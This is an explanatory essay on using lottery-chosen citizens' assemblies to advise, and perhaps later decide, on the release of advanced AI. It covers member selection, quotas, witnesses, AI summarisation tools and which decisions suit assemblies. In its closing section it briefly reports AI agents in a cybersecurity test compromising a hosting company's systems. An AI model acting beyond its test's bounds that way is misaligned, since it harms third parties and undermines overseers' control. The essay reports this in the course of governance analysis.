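# Citizens' Assemblies as Advisory Bodies on Advanced AI, and Whether They Can Lead to Binding Ones

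## Citizens' assemblies, advice and binding decisions

A citizens' assembly is a group of people, usually between 50 and 200, chosen by lottery to study a public question and recommend what to do about it. The members meet over several days or weekends to hear from experts and people with a stake in the matter, discuss the question in small groups with a facilitator, and vote on recommendations. These go to the convenor, the body that asked for them, which may be a government, a parliament or a company. The assembly's remit is the question the convenor sets, with any limits on the answer.

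Governments have convened citizens' assemblies on voting systems, abortion and climate policy. More recently, researchers, campaigners and some AI companies have become interested in using them to give the public a say over artificial intelligence. People disagree about whether members drawn by lot can usefully advise on the release of very capable AI systems, and whether an advisory assembly is a sensible first step towards one whose decisions are binding.

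### Polls, focus groups, consultations and juries

Political scientists use the word minipublic for a group chosen by lottery to resemble a population and deliberate on a public question. A citizens' assembly is a large minipublic. Everyday usage is looser. *Assembling an Assembly Guide*, a handbook from DemocracyNext, a non-profit that promotes citizens' assemblies, treats "jury", "panel" and "council" as other names for much the same thing, depending on size and country. Sortition, the selection of people for a public role by lottery, goes back to ancient Athens (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, *From Clicks to Consensus*, 2026). Modern organisers usually constrain the lottery so that the group matches the population on traits such as age, sex, region and education.

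An opinion poll also starts from a sample of the public, but its respondents answer without preparation. *What is a Citizens' Jury?*, from newDemocracy, an Australian foundation that runs these processes, contrasts a four-minute telephone call with 40 hours of deliberation in person. Escobar and Elstub, in *Forms of Mini-Publics*, acknowledge that surveys are excellent at adding up the opinions people already hold. A minipublic is an attempt to find out what people would think if they had the time and help to study the issue. Its result is therefore not a direct guide to what the wider public thinks today, which an elected convenor will also want to know.

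Focus groups are closer to citizens' assemblies in size and feel. The AI & Democracy Foundation's *What is the difference between deliberative processes and a focus group* (2026) distinguishes the two by purpose and preparation. A focus group collects existing preferences, usually for a product or a campaign, and its participants seldom get balanced information or the time to weigh a hard trade-off. The distinction can be unclear when a company convenes a panel about its own product, and the panel's name does not determine which kind it is.

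Anyone may reply to an open consultation, but those who do are mostly people who already care about the subject or have a professional interest in it. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Democratising AI* that the output of such self-selected groups may have only a weak claim to democratic legitimacy. A lottery reduces self-selection because organised and vocal groups don't choose who is invited, but it doesn't eliminate it because people can decline the invitation.

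The word "jury" can mean a citizens' jury or a court jury. A citizens' jury is a smaller minipublic than a citizens' assembly. Escobar and Elstub put it at roughly 12 to 25 people meeting over two to five days, while an assembly can run for months. A court jury is also chosen by lottery and hears evidence, but it decides a single case under existing law, and its verdict takes effect, unlike the recommendations of most citizens' assemblies.

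### Where the modern form came from

Escobar and Elstub credit the idea to the political scientist Robert Dahl, who in 1989 imagined a "minipopulus", a demographically representative group that would learn about an issue and inform both public opinion and decision-makers. But by the dates they give, similar groups already existed. Ned Crosby started citizens' juries in the United States in 1971, and Peter Dienel developed the planning cell, a German version, in the same decade. In the late 1980s, before the first citizens' assemblies, the Danish Board of Technology devised the consensus conference, in which 10 to 25 citizens advised parliamentarians on science and technology.

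The modern citizens' assembly began in British Columbia. In January 2004, 160 residents of the Canadian province, including a man and a woman from every electoral district, began comparing ways to elect its legislature. They published their case for change that December in *Making Every Vote Count* (British Columbia Citizens' Assembly, 2004), and the province put their proposal to voters the following May.

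Ireland adopted the method in 2012 with a constitutional convention of citizens and parliamentarians. The convention led to the referendum that legalised same-sex marriage in 2015. A second body, of citizens under an appointed chair, sat from 2016 to 2018 and preceded the referendum that lifted the constitutional ban on abortion. Advocates cite these two cases more often than any others when they argue that an assembly can make progress on a question where politicians are stuck.

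The OECD, the intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich democracies, calls what followed the "deliberative wave". OECD's *Innovative public participation* reports 733 processes in 34 countries between 1979 and 2023. To enter the database, according to a description of the OECD (2023) collection, a process needs a stratified lottery, at least one full day of deliberation and a public authority that commissioned it. The count therefore includes many short local juries but excludes panels that technology companies convene for themselves. Of the 148 cases that OECD's *Citizen participation and deliberation* records in member countries for 2021 to 2023, 103 were local or regional.

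The number of cases has grown, but by less than the headline totals suggest. An earlier OECD chapter by Ieva Česnulaitytė had 289 cases up to 2019, and 444 have been added since. The busiest year in the member countries, 2021, had 62, so 2020 to 2023 can account for only about 250 of the additions. The rest must be older cases that the OECD found later or that a wider search let in. The database is also incomplete. *2025 review* (2026), a summary of an annual German survey, gives 76 minipublics launched or completed in Germany in 2022, more than the OECD recorded for all its members in any year. The survey covers a wide variety of forms, so the two counts must use different definitions. On either count, public authorities now have a good deal of experience in running minipublics, but neither count measures how much power they handed over.

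### Four degrees of power

An assembly is consultative if its convenor may accept, change or reject its recommendations. The 2006 Dutch assembly on electoral reform was consultative because its proposal went to the government for consideration, and the government was free not to act on it.

Some convenors accept a duty to respond, which requires them to answer each recommendation in public and give reasons. This makes recommendations harder to ignore, but the convenor can still reject all of them. The usual example is East Belgium, Belgium's small German-speaking region, whose parliament must debate its assemblies' recommendations and explain why it rejects any of them.

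A third arrangement sends the assembly's proposal to a referendum. In British Columbia the members chose the voting system that went on the ballot, and the law set in advance the conditions under which the result would bind the government. Elections BC's *Chief Electoral Officer Announces Results of the Referendum on Electoral Reform* (2005) gives these as at least 60% of valid votes across the province and a majority in at least 48 of the 79 districts. The proposal won 57.69% of the vote, according to The Georgia Straight's *B.C. voters reject single transferable vote for the second time*, so it failed, as did a second referendum four years later. The outcome depended on the voters and on whoever wrote the thresholds, but the assembly controlled the proposal, which is much more than giving advice. Ireland's assemblies had less control, because politicians chose which of their recommendations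 to put to a vote.

An assembly is binding if its decision takes effect, within its remit, without the convenor's consent. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) grades the transfer of power over AI decisions on a six-level scale. It illustrates binding power with an invented case in which an assembly writes the rules on how AI systems may try to persuade people, and the rules apply as written unless a procedure agreed beforehand finds them infeasible. The paper also mentions a real body with binding power over a technology company, Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on whether individual posts stay up. Meta follows the board's rulings, but the members were not chosen by lot, and Meta did not design the board to represent the public. The board is evidence that a firm can bind itself on a narrow class of decisions, but it provides little evidence about whether a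 firm would hand those decisions to a citizens' assembly.

An assembly's remit matters as much as its degree of power. A binding decision on the tone of a chatbot's replies would change less than well-timed advice on whether to release a model at all. A convenor can also limit how long decisions bind. Ovadya and colleagues describe decisions that bind for two years, or until a model passes a particular test.

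### Who decides on advanced AI today

Advanced AI here means the most capable general-purpose models and the more capable systems that developers expect to follow them. A deployment decision is a choice about whether, when, to whom and under what conditions to make such a system available. The companies that build the models make most of these decisions. The leading developers have published safety frameworks that set out which dangerous capabilities they will test for and which safeguards they will put in place before a release. However, these frameworks are company policies, which the companies can rewrite.

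The same goes for the rules on how a released model behaves. In January 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a new "constitution" for them. Hélène Landemore reports in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that a small internal team wrote it, with input from the model and a handful of outside experts. Landemore is a political theorist who helps to design citizens' assemblies, so she is not neutral about them as a remedy, but her account of who decides is hard to dispute. She also reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026. At most a few hundred people can have helped to decide how it behaves for those users.

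Governments have some control over advanced AI, but it is limited. The European Union has a statute that places duties on developers of general-purpose models, and some American states have passed laws on advanced ones. Given those state laws, Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*, a March 2026 report on a protest in London, is a little sweeping when it describes the United States and Britain as lacking even the most basic AI regulation. But even when developers have duties to test and disclose, they usually still decide whether to release a model.

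A developer, a government or a parliament could therefore convene an assembly on advanced AI. A developer can act on a recommendation directly, by delaying a release or changing a default, but it alone decides whether to do so, and it can drop the exercise when it becomes inconvenient. A government or parliament has the public standing that a company lacks, but even if it accepts a recommendation, it may have to pass a law before it can order the developer to do anything.

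The main reason to involve the public, according to Seger and colleagues, is that individual companies decide for themselves which trade-offs between risk and benefit are acceptable, and competition between them rewards haste. The people who bear the risk have no part in the decision. That is a reason for some outside check, though regulators, courts or elected legislatures could also provide one. The case for an assembly in particular is that how much risk to accept for a given benefit is partly a matter of values, on which engineers have no special authority.

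### Advice first, power later

Many supporters of citizens' assemblies would start with ones that only advise. A government or developer would use these to learn how to recruit, inform and question members, and would transfer binding power later, once the method had proved itself. Ovadya and colleagues argue that organisations and the public both need practice, and that "taking on too much all at once can backfire". If members are badly informed, or an interested party can manipulate the process, a convenor bound by the result must accept a bad decision that it could have rejected as advice.

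Pull the Plug, a British campaign founded in late 2025, wants legally binding assemblies on how AI should be developed, with no advisory stage first. Even a gradual plan can improve deliberation without ever giving assemblies more power. Landemore, for example, proposes three tiers: a mass consultation run through the AI companies' own models, then online deliberation between participants, then national assemblies that lead up to a global one. Each tier deepens the deliberation, but none makes the result legally enforceable. She compares the final text with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but which governments face some consequences for flouting.

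The proposal to start with advice and move to power breaks down into four questions.

1. Can an assembly give useful advice on AI? Its members would have to understand enough of a technical and fast-moving subject, within the time they have, to say something the convenor did not already know or could not have got from a poll.
2. Is the advice used? A convenor can thank the members warmly and do as it had planned. The best evidence comes from outside AI, above all from the national climate assemblies, of which the French convention is the best known.
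3. Does the institution last? Learning by stages needs somebody to do the learning. If each assembly dissolves after its report and the next government sees no reason to call another, there is no body in place to which anyone could later give power.
4. Does advice lead to power? An advisory assembly might earn trust and with it a larger role. It might equally give its convenor the credit for having listened, at no cost, and so remove the pressure to go any further.

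A favourable answer to one of these questions does not imply a favourable answer to the others. An assembly could write excellent advice that its convenor adopts in full and still never come closer to a binding role, perhaps because a convenor satisfied with advice has no reason to give up its veto. That would be a respectable result for people who want better decisions on AI, but it would fail those who accepted the advisory stage only as a way to gain power.

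## How members are chosen, informed and brought to a decision

The value of an assembly's advice on AI depends heavily on who its members are and what they hear. Organisers invite people at random, choose the members from those who volunteer, and brief them before the hearings begin.

### Invitations and refusals

Organisers need a list of the population to draw names from, and most lists miss somebody. Spada and Peixoto point out in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) that electoral registers may leave out immigrants, homeless people and people who don't vote. French organisers, who lack a list, dial random telephone numbers instead. In Germany municipalities keep the population registers, so organisers of a national assembly have to draw municipalities before they can draw people. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) tests ways of doing this on data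 from the German assembly on nutrition.

Aachen, a German city near the Belgian border, has had a permanent citizens' assembly since 2023 and holds a new lottery every year. For the 2025 round, on transport, the city contacted 3,500 people to fill 56 seats, according to *When sortition becomes an institution*, an article by Mehr Demokratie, a German association that campaigns for more direct democracy. That was enough seats for 1.6% of the people contacted. The acceptance rate is a separate figure, the share of those people who volunteered. At a rate of 4%, for instance, Aachen would have had 140 volunteers, or two and a half for each seat.

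That 4% is the median that Spada and Peixoto calculate from 343 cases in the OECD's database. Nine in ten had a rate below 11%, and only four exceeded 40%. The figures are rough because about half the entries in the database have no acceptance rate and organisers count acceptance differently. A British assembly on Brexit in 2017 contacted 5,000 people, of whom 2,742 expressed interest and 1,155 agreed to enter the pool, so its organisers could have reported either 55% or 23%. Lever, in *Citizen assemblies and the challenges of democratic equality*, cites an older study with an average of 15% across all kinds of assembly, but only 4% for the larger and more demanding ones. An assembly on advanced AI would probably be one of the demanding ones.

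Spada and Peixoto list six reasons from earlier research why people refuse to take part, including a dislike of public meetings, clashes with other commitments, a feeling of being unqualified and a belief that nothing will come of it. If any of these reasons is correlated with particular views on the subject, the assembly will be biased, and inviting more people won't correct the bias. For an assembly on AI, people who already use the technology or are alarmed by it may be more willing than others to give up several weekends to discuss it.

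Better pay and a clearer promise of influence might persuade more people to accept, though nobody yet knows whether large payments would introduce their own bias. There is little evidence for some advocates' expectation that acceptance will also rise as assemblies become routine. Spada and Peixoto find acceptance rates of 10% and 7.5% for two assemblies in Ireland, which has held several, against 44% in Georgia and 17.5% in Bologna, where assemblies were practically unknown. Compulsory service would not fully solve the problem of skewed membership, since American court juries still lean towards white, older and more educated people even though jury service is mandatory.

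### The lottery among volunteers

The volunteers are rarely representative of the population. Graduates, for example, accept invitations more often than other people. Organisers therefore set quotas, such as 19 to 21 women on a panel of 40, and draw a panel that meets them all.

Quotas make the volunteers' chances unequal. If 70 graduates and 30 non-graduates volunteer for a panel of 20, and the quotas reserve 8 seats for graduates and 12 for non-graduates, each graduate has an 11% chance of a seat and each non-graduate has a 40% chance. No lottery can make these chances equal without breaking the quotas, but with six or seven overlapping sets of quotas, some lotteries make the chances much more unequal than the quotas require.

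The Sortition Foundation, a British organisation that recruits assemblies, used to fill panels one person at a time, choosing at random among those who seemed unlikely to break a quota later. This usually produced a valid panel, but nobody controlled each person's chance of being chosen. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) presented a replacement, LEXIMIN, which sets those chances first and then draws the panel.

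Call a panel valid if it has the right number of members, *k*, and meets every quota. LEXIMIN gives each valid panel *P* a probability λ(*P*). A volunteer's chance of a seat is the sum of the probabilities of all the panels that include that volunteer:

π(*i*) = Σ λ(*P*), over all valid panels *P* that contain volunteer *i*

These chances always add up to *k*, so the average across *n* volunteers is *k*/*n*. LEXIMIN picks the panel probabilities that make the smallest individual chance as large as the quotas allow. If several solutions tie, it raises the second-smallest chance as far as possible, then the third, and so on. A random draw with these probabilities then selects one panel.

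There are too many valid panels to list, so the program starts with a few. It finds the fairest probabilities for those, searches for the panel that would improve fairness most, adds it and calculates again. When no further panel would help, the solution is provably the best. A theorem guarantees that a fairly small set of panels is enough.

Flanigan and colleagues compared the two methods on data from ten real assemblies. In the largest pool, 1,727 people had volunteered for 110 seats, so the average chance of being chosen was 6.4%. The lowest chance any volunteer had was at most 0.03% under the older method and 2.6% under LEXIMIN. Across the ten assemblies, the lowest chance under LEXIMIN was between 26% and 65% of the average. The volunteers whom the older method nearly shut out had many traits that were common in the pool.

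The method also allows a public draw. For an assembly in Michigan, the organisers turned the result into 1,000 numbered panels and drew the three digits of the winning number from lottery machines. A volunteer on 47 of the panels could see that they had a 4.7% chance of a seat. A public draw seems well worth the effort for an assembly on AI, because people who lose the argument may suspect that a company or a campaign influenced the selection.

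One drawback of LEXIMIN is that it spreads the probability over few panels, so the selection of some volunteers can be strongly linked to that of others. De Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, propose giving every panel that meets the quotas the same chance of being chosen. This is equivalent to drawing names out of a hat repeatedly until a draw meets the quotas, but their program is much faster. It worked on 78 of 86 real selection problems. When they removed one set of quotas, such as age, panels chosen this way were more likely than LEXIMIN's to meet the missing quotas by chance. Volunteers' individual chances of selection are less equal than under LEXIMIN, but still more equal than under the Sortition Foundation's old method.

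Both algorithms distribute chances of selection only among volunteers, who at typical rates are about one in 25 of those invited. Quotas correct imbalances among the volunteers only on the traits they specify. In simulations with the older kind of algorithm, *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) found that groups covered by quotas got their proportional share, but other groups had no such protection. A panel can also match the population without being chosen by a fair lottery. In *Sortition and its Principles*, Gąsiorowska (2023) found that almost all the assemblies she examined were representative, though some had used selection methods that were far from random.

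Some members drop out after they are selected, and dropout is higher in some groups than in others. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) documents this in 25 American and Canadian assemblies and examines how best to choose reserves in advance. If an organiser publishes only the panel's first-day make-up, those figures may not match the group that votes.

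### What a hundred people can represent

Imagine that nobody refuses and that the organisers draw 100 members purely at random. If a share *p* of the population holds some view, the share among *n* members will fall within this distance of it 95% of the time:

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For a view held by half the population, a random sample of 100 members has a 95% margin of error of 9.8 percentage points, so the assembly could easily start with 41 supporters or 59. A view with 55% support in the country would be in the minority among the members about 13% of the time.

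A random draw of 100 members can include no one from a small group. If a group makes up 1% of the population, each member has a 99% chance of not belonging to it, so the chance that no member belongs to it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

| Members drawn at random | 95% margin for a view held by half the population | Chance of no member from a group that is 1% of the population |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15.5 points | 67% |
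| 56 | 13.1 points | 57% |
| 100 | 9.8 points | 37% |
| 200 | 6.9 points | 13% |
| 1,000 | 3.1 points | under 0.01% |

Spada and Peixoto report that the median panel size in the OECD's database is 40. The Aachen assembly has 56 members. The margins of error for these sizes assume a perfect random sample. Bias from refusals adds to that error and does not shrink as the panel grows.

Quotas set the number of members with each trait they cover, instead of leaving it to chance. They also make the panel's opinions more representative to the extent that opinions follow those traits, which may not be very far on a new subject like AI. Quotas don't cover combinations of traits unless the organisers set quotas for those too. In Spada and Peixoto's example, which uses gender and four other traits with five equal categories each, a panel would need at least 1,250 members to include one person of every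 combination.

A convenor can reserve a seat for a small group whose work AI may change a great deal, such as professional translators, but one translator can't show how much translators disagree. It would usually be better to call several translators as witnesses and fill all the seats by lottery.

An assembly could set quotas for attitudes to AI, just as the British assembly on Brexit matched its members to the referendum result. Such quotas would directly address the worry about enthusiasts and alarmists, and would make it harder for critics to dismiss the result as the work of a stacked panel. In a survey experiment with 1,308 respondents, *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs* found that involving a minipublic made a decision seem more legitimate, but that even minor biases in its membership substantially reduced this gain and larger ones could eliminate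 it.

However, most people's views on AI are less definite than a vote they cast in a referendum. Whoever writes the survey question decides the categories, and a question about chatbots would sort people differently from one about extinction. Volunteers can also give a false answer to improve their chances of selection. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2024) note in *Federated Assemblies* that the choice of traits is sometimes controversial and open to manipulation even with ordinary quotas. Every added quota also restricts the set of valid panels, which can lower the minimum chance of selection that LEXIMIN can guarantee each volunteer.

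A single loose quota on attitudes to AI seems sensible. The organisers could take one broad question from an existing national survey, such as whether people are more hopeful or more worried about AI, and allow a wide range around the national result. They should leave AI out of the first invitation, so that interest in the subject has less effect on who replies, and publish the members' starting views, which would show any remaining skew and give a baseline for measuring change.

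### Briefings and witnesses

Once chosen, members have little time. The average process in an OECD review took 3.7 full days, spread over 6.6 weeks. In the learning stage, experts give presentations and answer questions, usually after members have received written briefings.

In *Citizens’ assemblies*, Elstub and Khoban report research on minipublics which finds that the information members receive influences their opinions more than anything else in the process, especially early on, when they learn most. So whoever chooses the first few speakers has a lot of power over the outcome. The organisers usually choose them, and often an advisory board with members from different sides selects the witnesses and reviews the briefings. Elstub and Khoban regard such a board as essential but not sufficient, because its seats tend to go to people who already have influence.

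Choosing witnesses is harder for AI than for most subjects. Many of the people who know most about advanced models work for the companies that build them, own shares in those companies or depend on them for research funding and access. Refusing to hear from developers would reduce bias but leave an assembly less informed, because some relevant facts, such as the results of a model's pre-release tests, may be known only to its developer.

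The independent experts don't agree either. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. Bengio and Hinton have warned that advanced AI could lead to human extinction, and LeCun has dismissed the idea. Organisers of a climate assembly can base their briefing on broad scientific agreement about the causes of warming, but organisers of an AI assembly have no comparable agreement about catastrophic risk. The experts disagree partly about systems that don't exist yet, so nobody can settle the disagreement with data.

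There are several ways to choose witnesses under these conditions, and each fails differently:

- If the convenor chooses, the process is quick and cheap, but a developer that convenes an assembly on its own product would then control the evidence about it.
- An advisory board spreads the choice among several interests. It works badly if most of its technical members have ties to the industry, or if it leaves out views that none of its members holds.
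- The opposing sides can each nominate their own witnesses, as in a court. Members then hear each case from someone who believes it. But somebody must decide what the sides are, and the arrangement can make a fringe view look like half of expert opinion.
- The members can choose for themselves. Elstub and Khoban note that citizens' juries and consensus conferences give members more control than assemblies do. Early on, though, members don't know whom to ask for, and they may pick the names they have already heard.

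Combining these approaches would work better than using any one alone. A board without a developer majority could choose the first witnesses, and assembly members could have time and money to call others once they know what evidence they are missing. Developers would give evidence about their own models but have no say over who else speaks. Every witness, including those from campaign groups and safety charities, would declare employment, shareholdings and funding. If a claim relies on a company's internal tests, the assembly could ask a government testing body or an outside evaluator to comment on it.

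Kyi and colleagues propose "consent assemblies", which would decide whether and on what conditions companies may use people's data, for example to train generative AI. Members would hear about the data processing from different stakeholders. The proposal is a design exercise, so there are no results to show whether members could weigh these accounts against each other.

Equal speaking time isn't enough for balance, because if each witness gives a polished talk and leaves, members are likely to remember the better speaker. It would help if witnesses who disagree wrote a joint statement beforehand listing what they agree on, what they disagree on, and what evidence would change their minds. They could then question each other in front of the members. A briefing on a new model should also separate test results, expert predictions and choices about values, since members needn't defer to specialists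 on values.

### Small groups, drafts and votes

A facilitator in the small groups keeps to the timetable and draws out the quieter members. *Deliberative reason and the effect of minipublic configurations* (2025) compares 22 minipublics and finds that members' reasoning improved significantly where the organisers combined early group-building with long deliberation. Both are hard to provide if the convenor wants an answer about a model due for release the following week.

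The groups then write proposals, exchange them and revise them. Staff or outside specialists often help with the wording, as a committee of lawyers did in the French climate convention.

AI tools can take over some of this work. They can transcribe and translate the discussion, sort hundreds of comments by theme, summarise what each table said and suggest wording that more members could accept. Google DeepMind has built and tested a system that suggests such wording. With these tools, an assembly could hold more discussions at once than it could pay facilitators to run, and Landemore's proposal for a mass consultation depends on them.

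The risk is that a tool's summary drops a minority's objection or softens a demand. Members at other tables won't know, and small changes like these are hard to spot. If the tool comes from a developer whose products the assembly is discussing, the developer has an interest in how the result is worded. It could influence the wording unintentionally, because a company trains its models to describe contested subjects, including advanced AI, in a certain way.

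An assembly can reduce the problem by choosing a supplier that its recommendations won't affect, but an assembly on advanced AI may not find one with an equally good tool. Otherwise it can run the same transcript through models from competing companies and compare the results. Members should check any summary against their own notes before others rely on it, and a person should remain responsible for the final text. Members will also ask chatbots about the subject between sessions. An advisory board can't supervise those conversations, so the organisers would do well to discuss them openly with the members.

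At the end, the members vote, normally on each recommendation. Several practice guides, including the OECD's and newDemocracy's, suggest a threshold of around 80%. Spada and Peixoto explain that this appeals to people who worry about small samples because, if 80% of members support a proposal, even an error of 30 points would leave half the population in favour. They are not convinced, and point out that when an assembly writes its own proposals, nobody knows how opinion on them is distributed in the population.

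A threshold of 80% also allows 21 members out of 100 to block a proposal. On a deployment decision, the wording of the question determines which side benefits. If members vote on whether a company should delay a release, 21 of them can let the release go ahead, but if they vote on whether the company may release the model, 21 can stop it. An advisory assembly can avoid this by publishing the votes for and against each recommendation, with the minority's reasons, and leaving the convenor to explain how it interpreted a 60% majority.

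Even a perfectly representative panel might have decided differently with another facilitator or a more forceful member at one table. Spada and Peixoto compare a single assembly to one treatment group in a trial, and argue that only several independent panels could show what the public would conclude after deliberation. Using several panels is practical when they all rank the same fixed options, and much harder when each writes its own. For a question such as which of three release plans to prefer, a convenor could run two or three smaller panels side by side, and reverse the order of the witnesses in one to see how much the order matters.

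### Whether members learn enough to judge

Critics have said since Plato that the public isn't competent to decide complicated questions. The modern argument is partly about incentives. Joseph Schumpeter argued that people think carefully about what they buy but carelessly about policies, because most policies don't affect them directly. Anthony Downs added that ignorance is rational for a voter whose vote has almost no chance of changing anything. Critics of AI assemblies point to widespread public mistakes about vaccines, genetically modified food and nuclear power, and expect similar mistakes about AI.

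An assembly changes the incentives that Schumpeter and Downs describe. A member has one vote in a hundred instead of one in tens of millions, gets help understanding the subject and is usually paid. The mistakes people make in opinion polls are therefore weak evidence of what members would conclude, but better evidence of what they believe when they arrive, which a briefing has to address.

The direct evidence on learning is fairly encouraging. Studies of minipublics generally find that members know more afterwards and that their opinions on policy change. One of the larger experiments, America in One Room, brought together more than 500 randomly selected US registered voters for a weekend to deliberate on five national issues. A control group answered the same survey questions after the weekend and about a year later. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues,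 2024) found significant differences between the groups after a year in how people intended to vote and how they actually voted.

Changes of opinion on the issues seem not to last as long. According to PolicyEd, an educational site that discusses the experiment, participants moderated their views in the short run but later went back to their old ones, although they stayed more likely to take part in civic life. This needn't count against an assembly's advice, just as a jury's verdict doesn't lose its value if the jurors' interest in forensic science fades. But a convenor can't assume that former members will still support their recommendations a year later, when the AI models will also have changed.

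America in One Room did not deal with AI, and voting behaviour differs from the skill an AI assembly needs, which is judging between confident experts who contradict each other. There are also reasons for caution about deliberation in general. Gastil (2018), in *The lessons and limitations of experiments in democratic deliberation*, observes that the field has no integrated theory of what obstructs deliberation or exactly what benefits it brings, and that some reforms have had the opposite of their intended effects.

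Some prominent sceptics accept much of this evidence. Elstub and Khoban cite the philosopher Jason Brennan, who thinks democracies give too much power to ignorant voters but concedes that moderated deliberation can work. He worries that the method won't scale to whole political systems, and that parties and interest groups will pressure assemblies once they have authority. The second concern applies much less to an assembly that only advises.

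So ordinary people do seem able to understand a complex policy question well enough to discuss it sensibly, given enough time and a fair briefing, but their conclusions won't necessarily be correct. If specialists can't agree on the probability that a future model will escape human control, 100 people with four days of study won't produce a better estimate, and a convenor shouldn't ask them for one. Assembly members are much better placed to say what a developer should do while the specialists disagree, for example, how much delay is worth accepting to reduce a risk that nobody can measure. Ministers and company directors making that choice face the same difficulty, and most of them also rely on advisers for the technical part.

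A convenor could test members' competence on AI directly at modest cost. It could give members and a control group the same factual questions before and after the assembly, and ask members to explain the argument of a witness they disagree with. Poor results would be a reason to change the briefing or narrow the question before anyone relied on the advice.

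## Which decisions about advanced AI an assembly can advise on

Releasing an advanced AI model involves many decisions, and an assembly can give useful advice on only some of them. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) sorts an assembly's possible work into four tasks: stating values and acceptable risk, diagnosing a technical incident, choosing an emergency response, and reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. Xiyue would have assemblies state values and conduct reviews, keep them out of diagnosis, and have them set limits on emergency action in advance. The essay is short and offers no data, but its division fits fairly well with what developers have published about their own decisions.

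### Values, incidents, emergencies and reviews

Xiyue considers assemblies exceptionally well suited to saying what a society values and how much risk it will accept to get it. This question is about purposes and is not urgent, so slow deliberation is an advantage. Standard risk management supports the point about timing. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that an organisation should set its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before it analyses any particular risk.

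Most AI developers have not clearly defined a risk tolerance, meaning the maximum risk they will accept, stated as a probability and severity of harm. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the safety frameworks of 12 developers, and all 12 scored below 25% on this criterion. The frameworks often used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The grades depend partly on the graders' judgement, but a gap found in all 12 frameworks is probably real.

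*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against letting industry alone set risk tolerances, because appetites for risk differ between institutions and countries. It cites a survey of AI experts in which 51% to 78% agreed that third parties should set the thresholds for intolerable risk. Those third parties could be regulators rather than assemblies, though.

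Xiyue's example of an assembly that applied values well is the French climate convention, which turned an emissions target given by the government into policy proposals. An AI assembly would have to set its own target, and AI risk has no unit as convenient as a tonne of carbon. If the assembly only recommends that AI should be safe and fair, nobody will do anything differently. Its advice becomes useful when it ranks competing goals, such as earlier access for ordinary users and more time for hospitals to repair their computer systems.

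Assemblies are poorly suited to diagnosing incidents because, as Xiyue argues, the analysis has to be quick, it needs specialised knowledge, and the details may be dangerous to share. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) refers to an incident in which AI agents taking a cybersecurity test compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It's hard to see what 100 people drawn by lot could have added to an investigation of how the agents did it. But they could have advised beforehand on who should investigate such an incident, whether the investigators may work for the developer, and how soon they must publish their findings.

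Emergencies also need a quick response, but Xiyue argues that officials should still act within limits that the public has accepted, and that an assembly could help to set those limits in advance. Members can't foresee every emergency, and a list of expected events would soon be out of date, so they would do better to limit the measures that officials can take. For instance, they might recommend that an official may order a developer to suspend a model for 72 hours without notice, but needs a court's approval to extend the suspension and must publish the reasons for the order within a week.

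Reviewing an institution's conduct suits an assembly because it means comparing what the institution did with norms the public shares. But the reviewers need a clear standard. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about major steps like pausing development, which makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its word. A panel reviewing such a company would have to invent the standard after the event, when hindsight makes decisions that ended badly look careless. Instead, one assembly could write the standard in advance, and a panel of different people could later use it to judge the developer's decisions, given what the developer knew at the time.

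Other writers draw a similar line between values and technique. *The urban right to AI* (2026), on AI systems in public spaces, would give residents power over objectives, constraints and acceptable risks, and have experts work within those limits. In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Rose (2026) would have the public define values and priorities. Experts would implement them and manage matters beyond public view, such as national security.

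Technical questions and value judgments are harder to separate in practice. OpenAI warned that the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems. Setting how readily the safeguards step in means trading the convenience of honest users against the safety of possible victims, even though the decision looks technical. An assembly could say how much inconvenience is worth accepting, and engineers could then choose the setting, but only if someone tells the members that it exists.

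*The Last Vote* (2025) sorts decisions by their stakes instead. Its model uses hearings and public comment for low-risk uses of AI, and binding joint decisions, with vetoes for stakeholder groups, for high-risk ones. Giving the public more power as the stakes rise is reasonable, but the stakes alone don't show whether an assembly could handle a decision, because the riskiest decisions often allow the least time and involve the most secret evidence.

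### How quickly a release can happen

The release of Astra shows how little time there can be. On 7 August 2026, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's safety framework. A model reaches that level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

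- It can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, and develop working ways to exploit them, without human intervention.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), published the same day, reported that the company declined to give a specific time frame for the broad release. That release began on 3 September, with OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). An assembly would have had 27 days to advise from the first warning, or two from the confirmation, and nobody outside the company could have planned around the release date.

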